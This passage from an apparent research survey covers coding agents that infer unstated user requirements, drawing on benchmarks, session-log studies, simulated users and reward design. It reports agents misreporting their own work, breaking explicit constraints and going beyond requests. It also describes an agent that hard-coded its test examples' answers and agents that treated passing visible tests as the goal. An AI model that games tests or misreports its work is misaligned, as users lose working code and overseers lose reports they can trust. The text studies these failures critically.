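The client made mistakes even though it had the full requirements. The supervising model flagged 561 of 4,418 replies for changes, and in 53.5% of these cases the first draft was wrong. At least 300 first drafts, or 7% of the total, therefore contained errors. The supervisor corrected most of them before the agent saw the reply. A person who answers from memory has no such supervisor, so an agent that trusts every answer would probably do worse with real clients. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which builds simulated users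 from recorded coding sessions, also cites research in which simulated users behaved differently from real ones.

HiL-Bench would exclude the shop task because it rejects any blocker whose answer the agent could infer from the project, in this case from the logs. This makes the scores easier to interpret, since an agent can pass only by asking. It also removes cases where an agent could use evidence from the project to correct the user.

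The contradictory blockers are a partial exception. Someone who asks about northern California but names schools in the south may not have noticed the conflict, and a question would alert them to it. But the benchmark still assumes they know immediately which one they meant.

If somebody turned the shop task into a test of this kind, they would probably put "charge each order once" on the hidden list. The simulated owner would then reveal that requirement when asked a simple question about timeouts, which the real owner could not do. A test of whether an agent can discover the need would require a simulated owner who shares the real owner's mistaken belief and gives it up only when the agent presents the evidence from the logs.

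## What coding agents infer from the project without asking

In TiGanEval, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, simulated owners know only part of what their project needs and may be wrong about the rest. The project's code, records and behavior contain the evidence needed to correct them.

### Owners who are partly wrong

TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, which include machine-learning experiments and studies of devices. Each task has five true requirements that a program can check.

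Liu and colleagues started from tasks with complete instructions and used language-model agents to remove most of the information. One agent invented an owner who knew little of the specification and had a plausible but incomplete or mistaken idea of how to reach the goal. For each requirement the owner didn't know, this agent also chose where the evidence would be found, such as in a record, a replayable past run or an experiment. Another agent built the project and removed any sentence that stated a hidden requirement outright. Human experts then reviewed every task and repaired it if necessary. The finished instructions cover none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

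In one task, an owner named Marek wants a nightly check that reports when an online service's settings no longer match the approved ones. He says the order in which the machines list their settings shouldn't matter, because an earlier script raised false alarms over it. He doesn't mention that a problem lasting several nights should get only one row in the record, or that a problem that clears and then returns needs a new row. An agent can work out both requirements from the recorded runs and the project's code.

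When the agent submits its work, a program checks it on data that isn't in the visible records. If a requirement fails, GPT-5.6 Terra, which plays the owner, receives a description of one visible consequence, such as Marek seeing the same problem listed twice, and writes a complaint. The agent can ask questions at any time, but the owner answers only from what he knows and otherwise tells the agent to find out from the project. Neither sees the list of requirements or the score. The agent can submit up to four times.

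Liu and colleagues compare three conditions. In the Literal condition, they tell the agent to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification and not to infer anything else from the project. In the Partial condition, they give the agent the same incomplete instruction, but their prompt describes the owner's messages as evidence. They also warn the agent that the owner may be wrong about causes, and tell it to inspect the project and run experiments. In the Full condition, they use the Partial prompt with an instruction that states all five requirements, and allow one submission.

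### What the models delivered

The table gives the percentage of tasks on which eight leading models met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, within four | Full, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
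| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |

On the first submission, every model's success rate was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. The best model with the partial instruction, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-Pro, succeeded on 28.1% of the tasks.

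As in HiL-Bench, the drop is so large partly because a single miss fails the whole task. Counted by individual requirements, the eight models lost 23 to 43 points. MiMo-v2.6-Pro, for example, met 69.4% of the requirements on its first submission, compared with 94.1% when it had the full instruction. Chance doesn't explain a loss this large, since scores varied by only a few points across three repetitions with two of the models.

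The models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements under the Partial prompt, which encourages inference, than under the Literal prompt, which forbids it. Liu and colleagues did not test an ordinary prompt that does neither, so we can't tell how much a user would gain by adding the advice to treat instructions as evidence.

The Literal condition also didn't limit the models to what the instructions state. The instructions cover 14% of the requirements on average, yet the models met 26–50% of the requirements on their first submission. They may have disobeyed the Literal prompt, or met some requirements through ordinary good practice.

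### From a complaint to a rule

After the first submission, the models relied mostly on complaints. When the owner complained about a violated requirement, the models met it in their next submission 37–59% of the time. They met at most 18% of the remaining requirements that no complaint had covered.

The requirement behind a complaint is usually broader than the one failure the complaint describes. In one task, the owner reports that the program stopped reading a response without releasing its network connection. The requirement is to release the connection exactly once, whether reading finishes, fails or stops partway. An agent that fixes only the reported case will fail again, and its own tests may not reveal this if they cover only that case.

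In 40% of cases, the models still had not met a requirement two submissions after the complaint about it. But the same models met 84% of these requirements when the full instruction stated them, so they could usually write the necessary code when told the rule.

On Marek's task, GPT-5.6 Luna at first met only one of the five requirements, the one he had stated. When he complained about duplicate rows, it replayed records it had not yet consulted and adopted the project's own way of identifying a problem. This also fixed how the project handled recurring problems, which Marek had never mentioned, and Luna met all five requirements on its fourth submission. GPT-5.6 Sol met two of the five at first. It removed the duplicates Marek had described, but another symptom of the same fault appeared, and Sol then submitted the project twice without changing it.

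### Evidence that runs and evidence that must be read

With the partial instruction, the eight models kept 56–81% of their full score on software tasks, but only 30–66% on research tasks. Every model's success rate fell by more percentage points on software tasks because it started higher there. The average fell from 89% to 23% on software tasks and from 49% to 3% on research tasks.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of evidence available. When a program violates an unstated requirement, the agent can often find out by running it. In the shop, replaying a timeout might print two charges for one order. A research requirement, however, may concern the range of values to measure, the choice of controls or the budget. A study that covers the wrong range runs without an error, so the agent has to notice the right range in the records.

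*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), a case study, found that an agent transferred the rules written as explicit checks in the old code but missed those encoded in optional parameters and configuration values. For example, the old system prevented certain codes from being deleted and identified some of them by a value loaded from the database at startup. An agent that tested the new system by deleting an ordinary code would not notice if this rule were missing.

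Missing information also affects research tasks when there is no project to consult. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) removed details or made them vaguer in questions for agents that search for sources and write reports. For many questions, losing one key detail made the report cover less of what the user wanted. Missing limits on scope and vague technical terms usually hurt the reports more than missing preferences did.

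### How agents mishandled the evidence

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts from the Partial condition and assigned each one a main cause.

| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Replaced a rule documented in the project with one of the agent's own | 25 |
| Ran a replay that showed the violation, but never fixed it | 21 |
| Repaired the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| Followed the owner's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
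| Never ran the experiment that would have settled the question | 5 |
| Broke a requirement that had been working | 4 |
| Stopped working sensibly, for example by repeating the same action | 24 |

The first five causes all involve mishandled evidence and account for 72 of the failures. The sample also includes four smaller models, which mostly got stuck in loops. Without these models, mishandled evidence accounts for at least 68 of the 82 remaining failures.

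In 21 of these cases, a replay printed the violation and the agent still left it in place, much as reasoning models mention a missing number and answer anyway, so better searching would not have been enough. Only ten agents failed mainly because they trusted the owner over the records, which is the mistake a literal-minded agent would make in the shop. Agents more often failed because they trusted their own idea of how such a project should work.

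Some agents may simply have misunderstood the code. In *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) gave agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two pieces of code that did almost the same thing but looked different. The agents had to move everything equivalent into one shared place and leave only the real differences separate. The instruction was clear and included an example, but accuracy fell as the code grew longer. The agents preserved the code's behavior in over 90% of cases, but often failed to isolate the few lines that really differed.

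In TiGanEval, a full instruction also saves the model much of the work of interpreting code. The gap between the Full and Partial conditions therefore reflects both a failure to ask what the owner needs and a failure to understand the code that would answer the question.

### Planning before writing

Many coding tools offer a plan mode, in which the agent investigates and writes a plan before it changes anything. Liu and colleagues tested this mode with three models under the partial instruction. During planning, the agent could read files, replay records, run experiments and ask the owner questions, but it could not edit the project.

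Success on the first submission stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi K3, and fell from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These declines amount to only three and two tasks, so the share of requirements met is a clearer measure. It rose by about 4 points for Luna and fell by 14 and 11 points for the other two. The agents often stopped exploring too early, then wrote and carried out a plan that covered only part of the need.

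An agent may also discover some requirements only by running its own unfinished work, which it can't do until it is allowed to edit. *SWE-Clar* found that agents did better when they had to finish asking questions before coding, but its clients already knew what they wanted. The two results are compatible if an early deadline helps agents question a well-informed client but doesn't help them investigate a project.

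### How much an agent could have inferred in real projects

TiGanEval can't show how often a project reveals what its owner left out, because the researchers put the evidence in the project themselves. They also examined 100 real sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added afterwards in these sessions.

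The second figure is generous because the annotators counted a requirement as inferable if anything earlier in the session pointed to it, including errors that appeared after the agent had started work. An agent could have used such an error to fix its work before the user complained, but might not have been able to meet the requirement at the first attempt. The annotators also knew what the user later requested, which made clues much easier to recognize.

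Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, applied a stricter standard to 61 tasks in which a user adds requests step by step. They classified 147 later groups of requirements. Earlier requests supported the general direction of 42 of these groups (29%), but settled the exact behavior for only 16 (11%). Another 85 (58%) depended on new information from the user or on a discovery that nobody could have made earlier.

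Feng, Wu and colleagues designed these sequences from public requests, so the percentages don't describe users in general. The contrast with 52% mostly shows how much the answer depends on what counts as inferable. By either standard, an agent that used every available clue would still need the user to state many requirements.

### Short requests from real projects

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) also gives agents incomplete instructions, but the people who wrote them know what they want. Its 100 tasks come from changes to 12 open-source projects, and the requests are written like messages to a colleague. One is a 549-character report that a database backlog keeps growing until someone restarts the system. Snorkel AI compares it with a 5,888-character SWE-bench Pro instruction that specifies individual functions.

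The developers allow tests of three kinds of requirement: behavior the instruction requests, practices the existing code depends on, and general good practice with no defensible alternative. For example, an agent should use a project's existing login system without being told to, and should not return 20 million items in a single response. It doesn't have to guess what the original programmer named a directory. Tests written in advance often assume such names, so another agent reads each submitted solution and adapts the tests to it, following a procedure written by an expert.

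On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 passes the behavioral tests in 61.8% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 60.0%. When the code must also meet quality standards and fit the rest of the project, the rates fall to 39.3% and 36.8%. Progress has been fast; the older Claude Opus 4.8 passed the behavioral tests in 44.2% of attempts.

Each task also has a version with additional hints, and agents' results on these versions suggest that missing knowledge is part of the difficulty. As of July 2026, agents had collectively met the full standard on only about half of the tasks without hints, but had solved all but about five with them. The hints may have helped agents diagnose a fault as well as infer what the user wanted, so the difference doesn't measure inference alone.

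### When the requirement is already in writing

Agents also miss requirements that somebody has written down. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on taking over projects partway through. The agent received the earlier conversation, often more than a hundred messages long, along with the current files and a new request. It had to work out which earlier requirements still applied and make the requested change.

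Agents completed an average of only 4.95% of the 37 tasks across six combinations of a model and a coding tool. GPT-6 Astra completed four tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed two. When the researchers supplied a correct list of the current requirements, the average rose only to 8.11%. With this list, 91% of the agents' projects still met the older requirements, but only 9% passed the test of the new change. Failure to infer requirements therefore can't be the main obstacle. The low rate may also mean that the tests require details missing from the list, a fault that OpenAI found in other coding benchmarks.

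*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building or improving other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. When building from scratch, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases for testing its work. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six new cases. Eleven of the 50 builds scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the new cases. One had the answers to its two examples written into the code.

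The new cases tested things that the written requirement stated but the examples left out, so no builder had to guess an unstated need. Many of the finished agents also crashed or ran out of time, which has little to do with intent. Still, several builders treated a good score on the examples as the customer's goal. An agent with that habit would accept a retry module as soon as the checkout went through.

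In a smaller experiment on two of these tasks, average scores on the new cases were about 30 points higher when builders had two examples instead of none. Four examples were no better than two. Wang, Qian and colleagues also told builders to write further cases of their own and run the finished agent end to end. The average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task, which was within the normal variation between builds, and hardly changed on the other.

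### Whether RLVR explains the gap

We can't tell from these studies whether RLVR caused the results. They all tested finished models, whose developers had combined several kinds of training, and none compared a model before and after RLVR. Liu and colleagues did no training, because of the cost. RLVR could be a cause, since a model rewarded for passing tests might well learn to stop once the visible work is done.

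Several training histories could produce this gap. The training tests may have ignored unstated needs, or they may have rewarded habits that suit most projects. Such habits would fit the 25 failures in which an agent followed its own rule instead of the project's. RLHF could have contributed if people preferred answers that did exactly what they asked for. It is also possible that the models would have done even worse without RLVR.

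The better results on software don't establish whether RLVR teaches models to infer what stakeholders mean, either. Developers use RLVR heavily for code, but the software tasks also offer more evidence that an agent can check by running code, and the models did better on these tasks even with full instructions.

GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash performed similarly with full instructions, succeeding on 78.1% and 81.3% of tasks, but differed more with partial instructions, when their first submissions succeeded on 10.9% and 25.0%. A model's skill at building what an instruction describes evidently doesn't determine how well it infers what the instruction leaves out. The two models' training may account for the difference, but comparing finished models can't show which part of the training is responsible.

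TiGanEval also has no human baseline. The reviewers checked that evidence for every requirement existed, but nobody measured how much of it a good programmer would find with the same instruction and similar effort. If programmers met all five requirements at the first attempt in 90% of tasks, the models would be missing an ordinary professional skill. If programmers managed only 30%, the best model would already be about as good as they are. The size of the gap also depends on the task design, because the researchers built the tasks so that following the instruction literally would fail.

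The results don't cover any Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 models, so they don't establish that all leading models have this weakness. Claude's absence is unfortunate because Anthropic explicitly wants its models to attend to needs that users don't state. Claude Opus 5 drafted the tasks, however, which might have given Claude models an advantage. Claude and GPT models have similar scores on Senior SWE-Bench, but that benchmark doesn't include owners who are wrong about their own project.

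Researchers could use TiGanEval to compare one model before and after RLVR, but the published stages of Tülu 3 are probably too weak for this. The four smaller models in TiGanEval, with 9 to 35 billion parameters, never met all five requirements with the partial instruction, and one of them met all five in only 15.6% of tasks even with the full instruction. The comparison needs a model that can already complete the tasks with the full instruction, and developers of such models seldom publish intermediate checkpoints.

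## What happens with real users

The owners in TiGanEval and the clients in *SWE-Clar* are language models working from a brief someone else wrote. Real users decide for themselves what to ask for, when to object and when to give up. Recordings of their sessions show how often they correct an agent, but don't always show why they did.

### Who is in the recordings

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public GitHub projects. The developers had installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs their conversations with coding agents, and had agreed to publish the logs. Entire links each session to the resulting commit (a saved set of changes to the project) and records which lines the agent wrote and which the human wrote.

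The September 2026 version of the dataset covers 589 users, mostly people who work on open-source software and were early adopters of a new tool. About 69% of the sessions are with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and about 16% come from Entire's own project. For comparison, Anthropic has analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) examined 4,782 sessions from the code editors of JetBrains, a software company. Just over half contained only one user message. In sessions with at least three messages, bug fixes and new features made up 45% of the messages, compared with 94% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The other messages included requests for explanations, plans and reviews. The mix of requests was different again in *SWE-chat* and two other public collections,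 so the rates below describe particular groups of users.

### Successful sessions and discarded code

Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each *SWE-chat* transcript and rated the session's success from 0 to 100. It gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50, and the average was 73.2. Human ratings of 100 sessions were similar overall, with 88 at 50 or more, but the two raters often disagreed about individual sessions.

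The true success rate is probably lower, because the dataset leaves out sessions where the user abandoned the agent's work entirely and so never made a commit. If such sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, the average would be 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would be 51.2.

Only 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit, up from 44.3% in the April 2026 version of the dataset. Users chose not to commit about 30% of all agent-written lines, which accounts for most of the rest. A discarded line may come from an experiment or a temporary script, so it does not necessarily mean that the agent misunderstood the user.

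A committed line also doesn't necessarily meet the user's needs. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. Users kept more of the agent's lines in these sessions (65.0%) than when they wrote some of the code themselves (55.9%). But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 added lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in jointly written ones. Few people ask an agent to stop strangers from running commands on their server, though nearly everyone would want it to. The comparison is rough, because vibe coding may be more common in some kinds of projects than others, and a third of all the warnings came from a single rule about automated build scripts. Still, users evidently accept code that doesn't meet needs they haven't thought to check.

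The shop owner would probably do the same. The plain retry module gets the checkout working, so the owner would commit it, and little in the transcript would lead a model to rate the session a failure.

### What pushback measures

In *SWE-chat*, users objected to Claude Code's work in 50.2% of turns, where a turn is one message from the user and the agent's work in response. They interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they let it finish and then pushed back in their next message. The paper's abstract rounds the total to 50%.

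A message counts as pushback if it corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that something is broken. Corrections include changes of direction, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", so an agent can understand a request correctly and still get pushback. The labels are also imperfect, because the small model that assigned them, Qwen 3.5 9B, agreed with human annotators about whether a message was pushback 79% of the time on a sample of 100 messages.

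These figures are compatible with the high success ratings. Sessions in the dataset average about 13 user messages, and a user can correct the agent in half of those messages and still end up with working code. The success rating mostly reflects the end result, and pushback reflects how much work the user had to do to reach it.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions, including the first version of *SWE-chat*, to find out what users were objecting to. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer's reaction showed that something had gone wrong, then to filter out those that lacked evidence, which removed almost half. Human experts checked a sample of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of the sample to be genuine. An episode can belong to more than one category.

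| What the agent did | Share of episodes (%) |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 |
| Misdiagnosed the project or a technical problem | 11.6 |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2 |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9 |

Agents misread the developer's intent in about a quarter of the episodes. In 44% of these cases, or 12% of all episodes, the developer had left something important out of the request. For example, one developer who asked for pagination wanted separate pages to click through, but the agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls.

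Developers complained most often about the agent ignoring requirements they had stated. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, but the agent expanded it into a full migration. An agent that inferred every unstated need would still get many of these complaints if it ignored what users had told it.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, these episodes became less frequent per turn. The share of them involving faulty code fell, while the shares involving broken constraints and misreported work rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favor correct code because tests can measure it, whereas it is harder to measure whether a model obeyed a developer's constraints. RLVR could produce this pattern, but the models, the products and their users all changed during the period, so the trend is weak evidence for any one cause. The share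 involving misread intent showed no significant trend in either code editors or terminal-based tools.

Users can object only to what they notice. Tang and colleagues leave out cases where a developer silently fixed or rejected the agent's work, since the logs don't show them. The duplicate charges would also be missing, because the shop owner would learn of them weeks later from angry customers and would probably report them as a bug in a new session.

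### How often agents ask

In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. An appendix that groups messages by purpose lists rates of 6.8% for requests to write or change code and 2.7% for requests to explain or test it. Baumann and colleagues do not explain how these figures fit with the overall rate of 3%. Their example of such a stop uses Claude Code's question tool, so they may have missed questions the agent wrote as ordinary text.

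Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports more favorable results from 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted Claude more often as tasks became harder, but their interruptions increased more slowly than Claude's questions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

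Anthropic found that Claude asks questions more often than users interrupt it, but *SWE-chat* found the opposite. In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted in 3.5–5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and Claude asked questions in 3.0–3.2%. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that their rate was so much lower than Anthropic's. The users may have differed, since Anthropic sampled from all interactive use of its product. The period may also matter, since *SWE-chat* runs to September 2026 and Anthropic's data end early that year. The two may also have counted different things as questions.

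Anthropic used Claude to group the agent's reasons for stopping. The most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%). Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The agent also stopped to get a password or other access (12%) or approval for an action (11%). Offering a choice between approaches can bring out a preference the user hadn't mentioned, but asking for a password doesn't show how well the agent understood the task.

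Interruptions have equally mixed causes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns and new users in about 5%. Experienced users also let Claude work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, about twice the rate of new users. They seem to supervise by watching and stepping in, so a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agent understands them less well.

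Neither source measures how many turns called for a question. Asking in 3% of turns might be enough if almost all requests were clear, but it would be far too little if a third of them left out something the agent could not find in the project. Benchmarks such as HiL-Bench can measure this because their designers know which information is missing.

### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. The new version treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions. If the shop's logs show that following an instruction literally would charge customers twice, the instruction is no longer the best evidence of what the owner wants. Anthropic's constitution similarly warns against reading requests too literally or too liberally.

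Neither company wants a model to act on its own idea of what is good for people. In an earlier explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI described a chain of command in which models follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. It rejected letting models decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what benefits society.

These statements describe what the companies want, and their models may behave differently. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present OpenAI's evaluations of how well models follow the Model Spec, which they call a "north star" for continuing changes to the company's systems. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. If Claude asks more often on hard tasks, that training is an obvious explanation, so the behavior can't be credited to RLVR on ordinary coding problems.

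Products give agents tools for checking their understanding. In Claude Code, the AskUserQuestion tool pauses the work and shows the user a question with several possible answers. *SWE-chat* contains 8,601 calls to this tool among almost two million tool calls. Ready-made answers are easy to choose from, but they help only if the agent has thought of the right ones. For example, a shop owner asked to choose between three and five retries will not learn from the question that the first payment went through.

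Claude Code also has a plan mode, where the user has to accept the agent's plan before it starts on the code. The agent presents the plan by calling a tool named ExitPlanMode, which accounts for only 0.1% of tool calls in *SWE-chat* but was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Many users evidently see from the plan that the agent is about to do something they don't want, and can stop it before it does any damage. But a plan can't show them a problem that neither they nor the agent has noticed, and in TiGanEval plan mode did not help agents find more of the unstated requirements.

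By default, Claude Code also asks for permission before each action, which gives users another chance to object. But a user who approves an edit to the payment code may know which file will change and still not know whether customers will be charged twice.

### Whether simulated users can stand in for real ones

Developers can't have a person take part in every training attempt, and even evaluations with real people are slow and expensive. They therefore rely on simulated users, which are useful only if agents have much the same difficulties with them as with people.

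In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users built on different language models. A combined score from 0 to 100 measured how closely the simulated users matched people in conversation, the agent's success rate, and ratings of the agent's work. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

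Simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all the information at the start, showed little uncertainty, and adjusted without complaint to an agent's mistakes when a person would have objected. This made the agent's job easier than it was with real people and raised its success rate. An agent trained with such users would also have little reason to learn to ask questions, because it would usually get the information anyway.

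τ-bench gives a point if the shop's or airline's database ends up in exactly the expected state. The study also found that this score was only weakly related to how people rated the quality of the service, so training on it would not necessarily produce an agent that customers liked better.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared success rates at different levels of difficulty. They took 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks and sorted them into six levels by how often an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded with a simulated customer, from none of five runs to all five. They then measured the gap between simulated and real customers as

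E = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + … + w₆|h₆ − s₆|,

where hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human sessions at that level.

For participants in the United States, E was 15.1 percentage points. Most of this gap doesn't show in the overall averages. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with these participants and 50% of the time with simulated users, the latter because of how the tasks were chosen. But on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

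Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five runs in a row, so some tasks in the lowest group were probably easier than they looked. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between dialects. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time and E was 11.7 points. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded only 39.4% of the time, and the simulated user was a poorer substitute for them, with an E of 20.3 points.

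An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

The people in both studies played customers whose needs the researchers had written for them, so the results show how people phrase and reveal needs they already know about, but not how they behave when they have overlooked one. Neither study involved coding.

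In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user for coding from 20,859 sessions with a commercial assistant. They classified each message by whether it described the problem clearly and whether the user suggested a correct cause, an irrelevant one, a wrong one or none. Among the sessions that changed code, 53% began with a clear problem and no suggested cause. Only 19% began with a clear problem and a correct cause, although many benchmarks portray users as providing both throughout. The simulated user changes style from one message to the next at the frequencies found in the real sessions. For example, it may insist that a bug comes from the template and not the time zone, when the time zone is the cause.

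The researchers ran four agents on 50 tasks with this changing user and with one who was always clear and correct. They scored each solved task as

(K + 1 − k) / K,

where K is the maximum number of turns and k is the number used, so that a quick solution earns more than a slow one. With the changing user, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 0.656 to 0.580 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.688 to 0.668, while Kimi K3's rose from 0.428 to 0.470. An idealized user therefore made the benchmark easier for most of the agents, but not equally so.

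The ranking also depended on how long the conversation could last. On the full set of 72 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 31.9% in the first turn and GPT-6 Astra 12.5%. By the eighth turn, GPT-6 Astra led by 81.9% to 76.4%, a difference of only four tasks. Wu and colleagues matched how often real users speak in each style, but they did not test whether agents would get the same results with real people.

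*SWE-WhatIf* tries to imitate particular users. It extracts from a recorded session what the person wanted, what they would accept, and what prompted each request. A language model then plays that person with a new agent. If the person complained about an early commit, for example, the model complains only if the new agent also commits too early.

The researchers tested this on 89 sessions. They ran one agent that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and another that avoided them. They scored each agent on how many of the user's goals it met and how many messages the user had to send. If the simulated user was realistic, the second agent should have done better. It did better on 52 sessions, worse on 23, and tied on 14. With three other kinds of simulated user, the two agents' results did not differ significantly.

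Simulated users are still far from exact imitations of real ones. In about half of the replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real one had never requested. In a separate study, 16 people read simulated replies based on their own sessions and marked 49% as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

*SWE-WhatIf* also assumes that the user was satisfied with everything they didn't object to, and its simulated user asks only for what the real one asked for. If the shop owner accepted the plain retry module in the recorded session, the simulated owner would accept it from every new agent.

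## Rewards built to teach intent

A reward can teach a model about intent only if somebody knows what the user needs and the score depends on it. In most of the experiments that follow, researchers or annotators decided what the user needed in advance and hid the answer. Such a reward is almost as easy to check as a mathematics answer, but people have already done the hard part of finding out what the user needed. Other methods get the answer from a finished piece of work, a checklist or real users' reactions, each of which leaves something out.

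### A price for every question

Trinh and colleagues, who built HiL-Bench, also used it for training. They had a list of every blocker, so they could score each question as soon as the agent asked it. A question that targets an unresolved blocker earns 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated one costs 0.1. At the end, the agent also receives the share of blockers it discovered. If a task has four blockers and the agent resolves three of them with five questions, it earns

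3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45.

An agent that asks no questions receives a reward of 0. The researchers preferred this design to rewarding Ask-F1 directly because Ask-F1 gives no feedback until the task is over.

The penalty for an irrelevant question is small, at 0.1. On a task with four blockers, a hit earns 0.3 plus 0.25 for coverage. If a question has probability q of being a hit, its expected reward is 0.55q − 0.1(1 − q), which is positive when q is above about 0.15. An agent can therefore earn a positive net reward from its questions even if five out of six are irrelevant.

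The researchers trained Qwen3 32B on 120 database tasks and, separately, on 120 programming tasks. On 30 other tasks of the same type, the trained models found more blockers, asked a larger share of relevant questions and solved more tasks. The reward did not depend on whether the final code or query worked, so the extra solutions presumably came from better information. Training on either type of task also improved questions on the other type, though by less than training on that other type did.

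The test set has only 30 tasks, so one extra success raises the success rate by 3.3 percentage points, and the size of these gains is uncertain. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. But every HiL-Bench task has three to five blockers, so the model may also have learned that something is always missing. The higher precision suggests it learned more than that. A better test would include tasks with no missing information, on which a model with good judgment would ask no questions.

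The annotators supplied the true intent, and each task went through five or six rounds of human review. That is a lot of work for 300 tasks, and RLVR normally uses many thousands.

### Which questions are worth asking

Vijayvargiya and colleagues needed much less human labor. They trained CLARITI, an eight-billion-parameter model that only writes questions. A simulated user answers them, and a separate agent then writes the code.

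The researchers first studied what makes a question useful, then based the reward on the results. The more obvious reward would be whether the coding agent's code passes its tests, but that would require a full run of the agent for every set of questions, and a failed run would not show whether the questions caused the failure.

They began with the 700 rewritten issues on which missing information had roughly halved an agent's success rate. For each category of information, they calculated a Shapley value, which measures how much the category changes a prediction of success after accounting for the other categories. Error messages and similar details had the highest average value (0.183), followed by guidance on implementation (0.098). A description of the correct behavior had a value of only 0.057. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative.

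Next, they examined which questions a user could answer. They counted a question as answerable if the original issue contained the answer and the shortened version did not. A user can share an error report or say which version of Python is installed, but probably doesn't know the order in which a program's internal components run. When models asked more questions, a smaller share were answerable and the coding agent's success rate leveled off.

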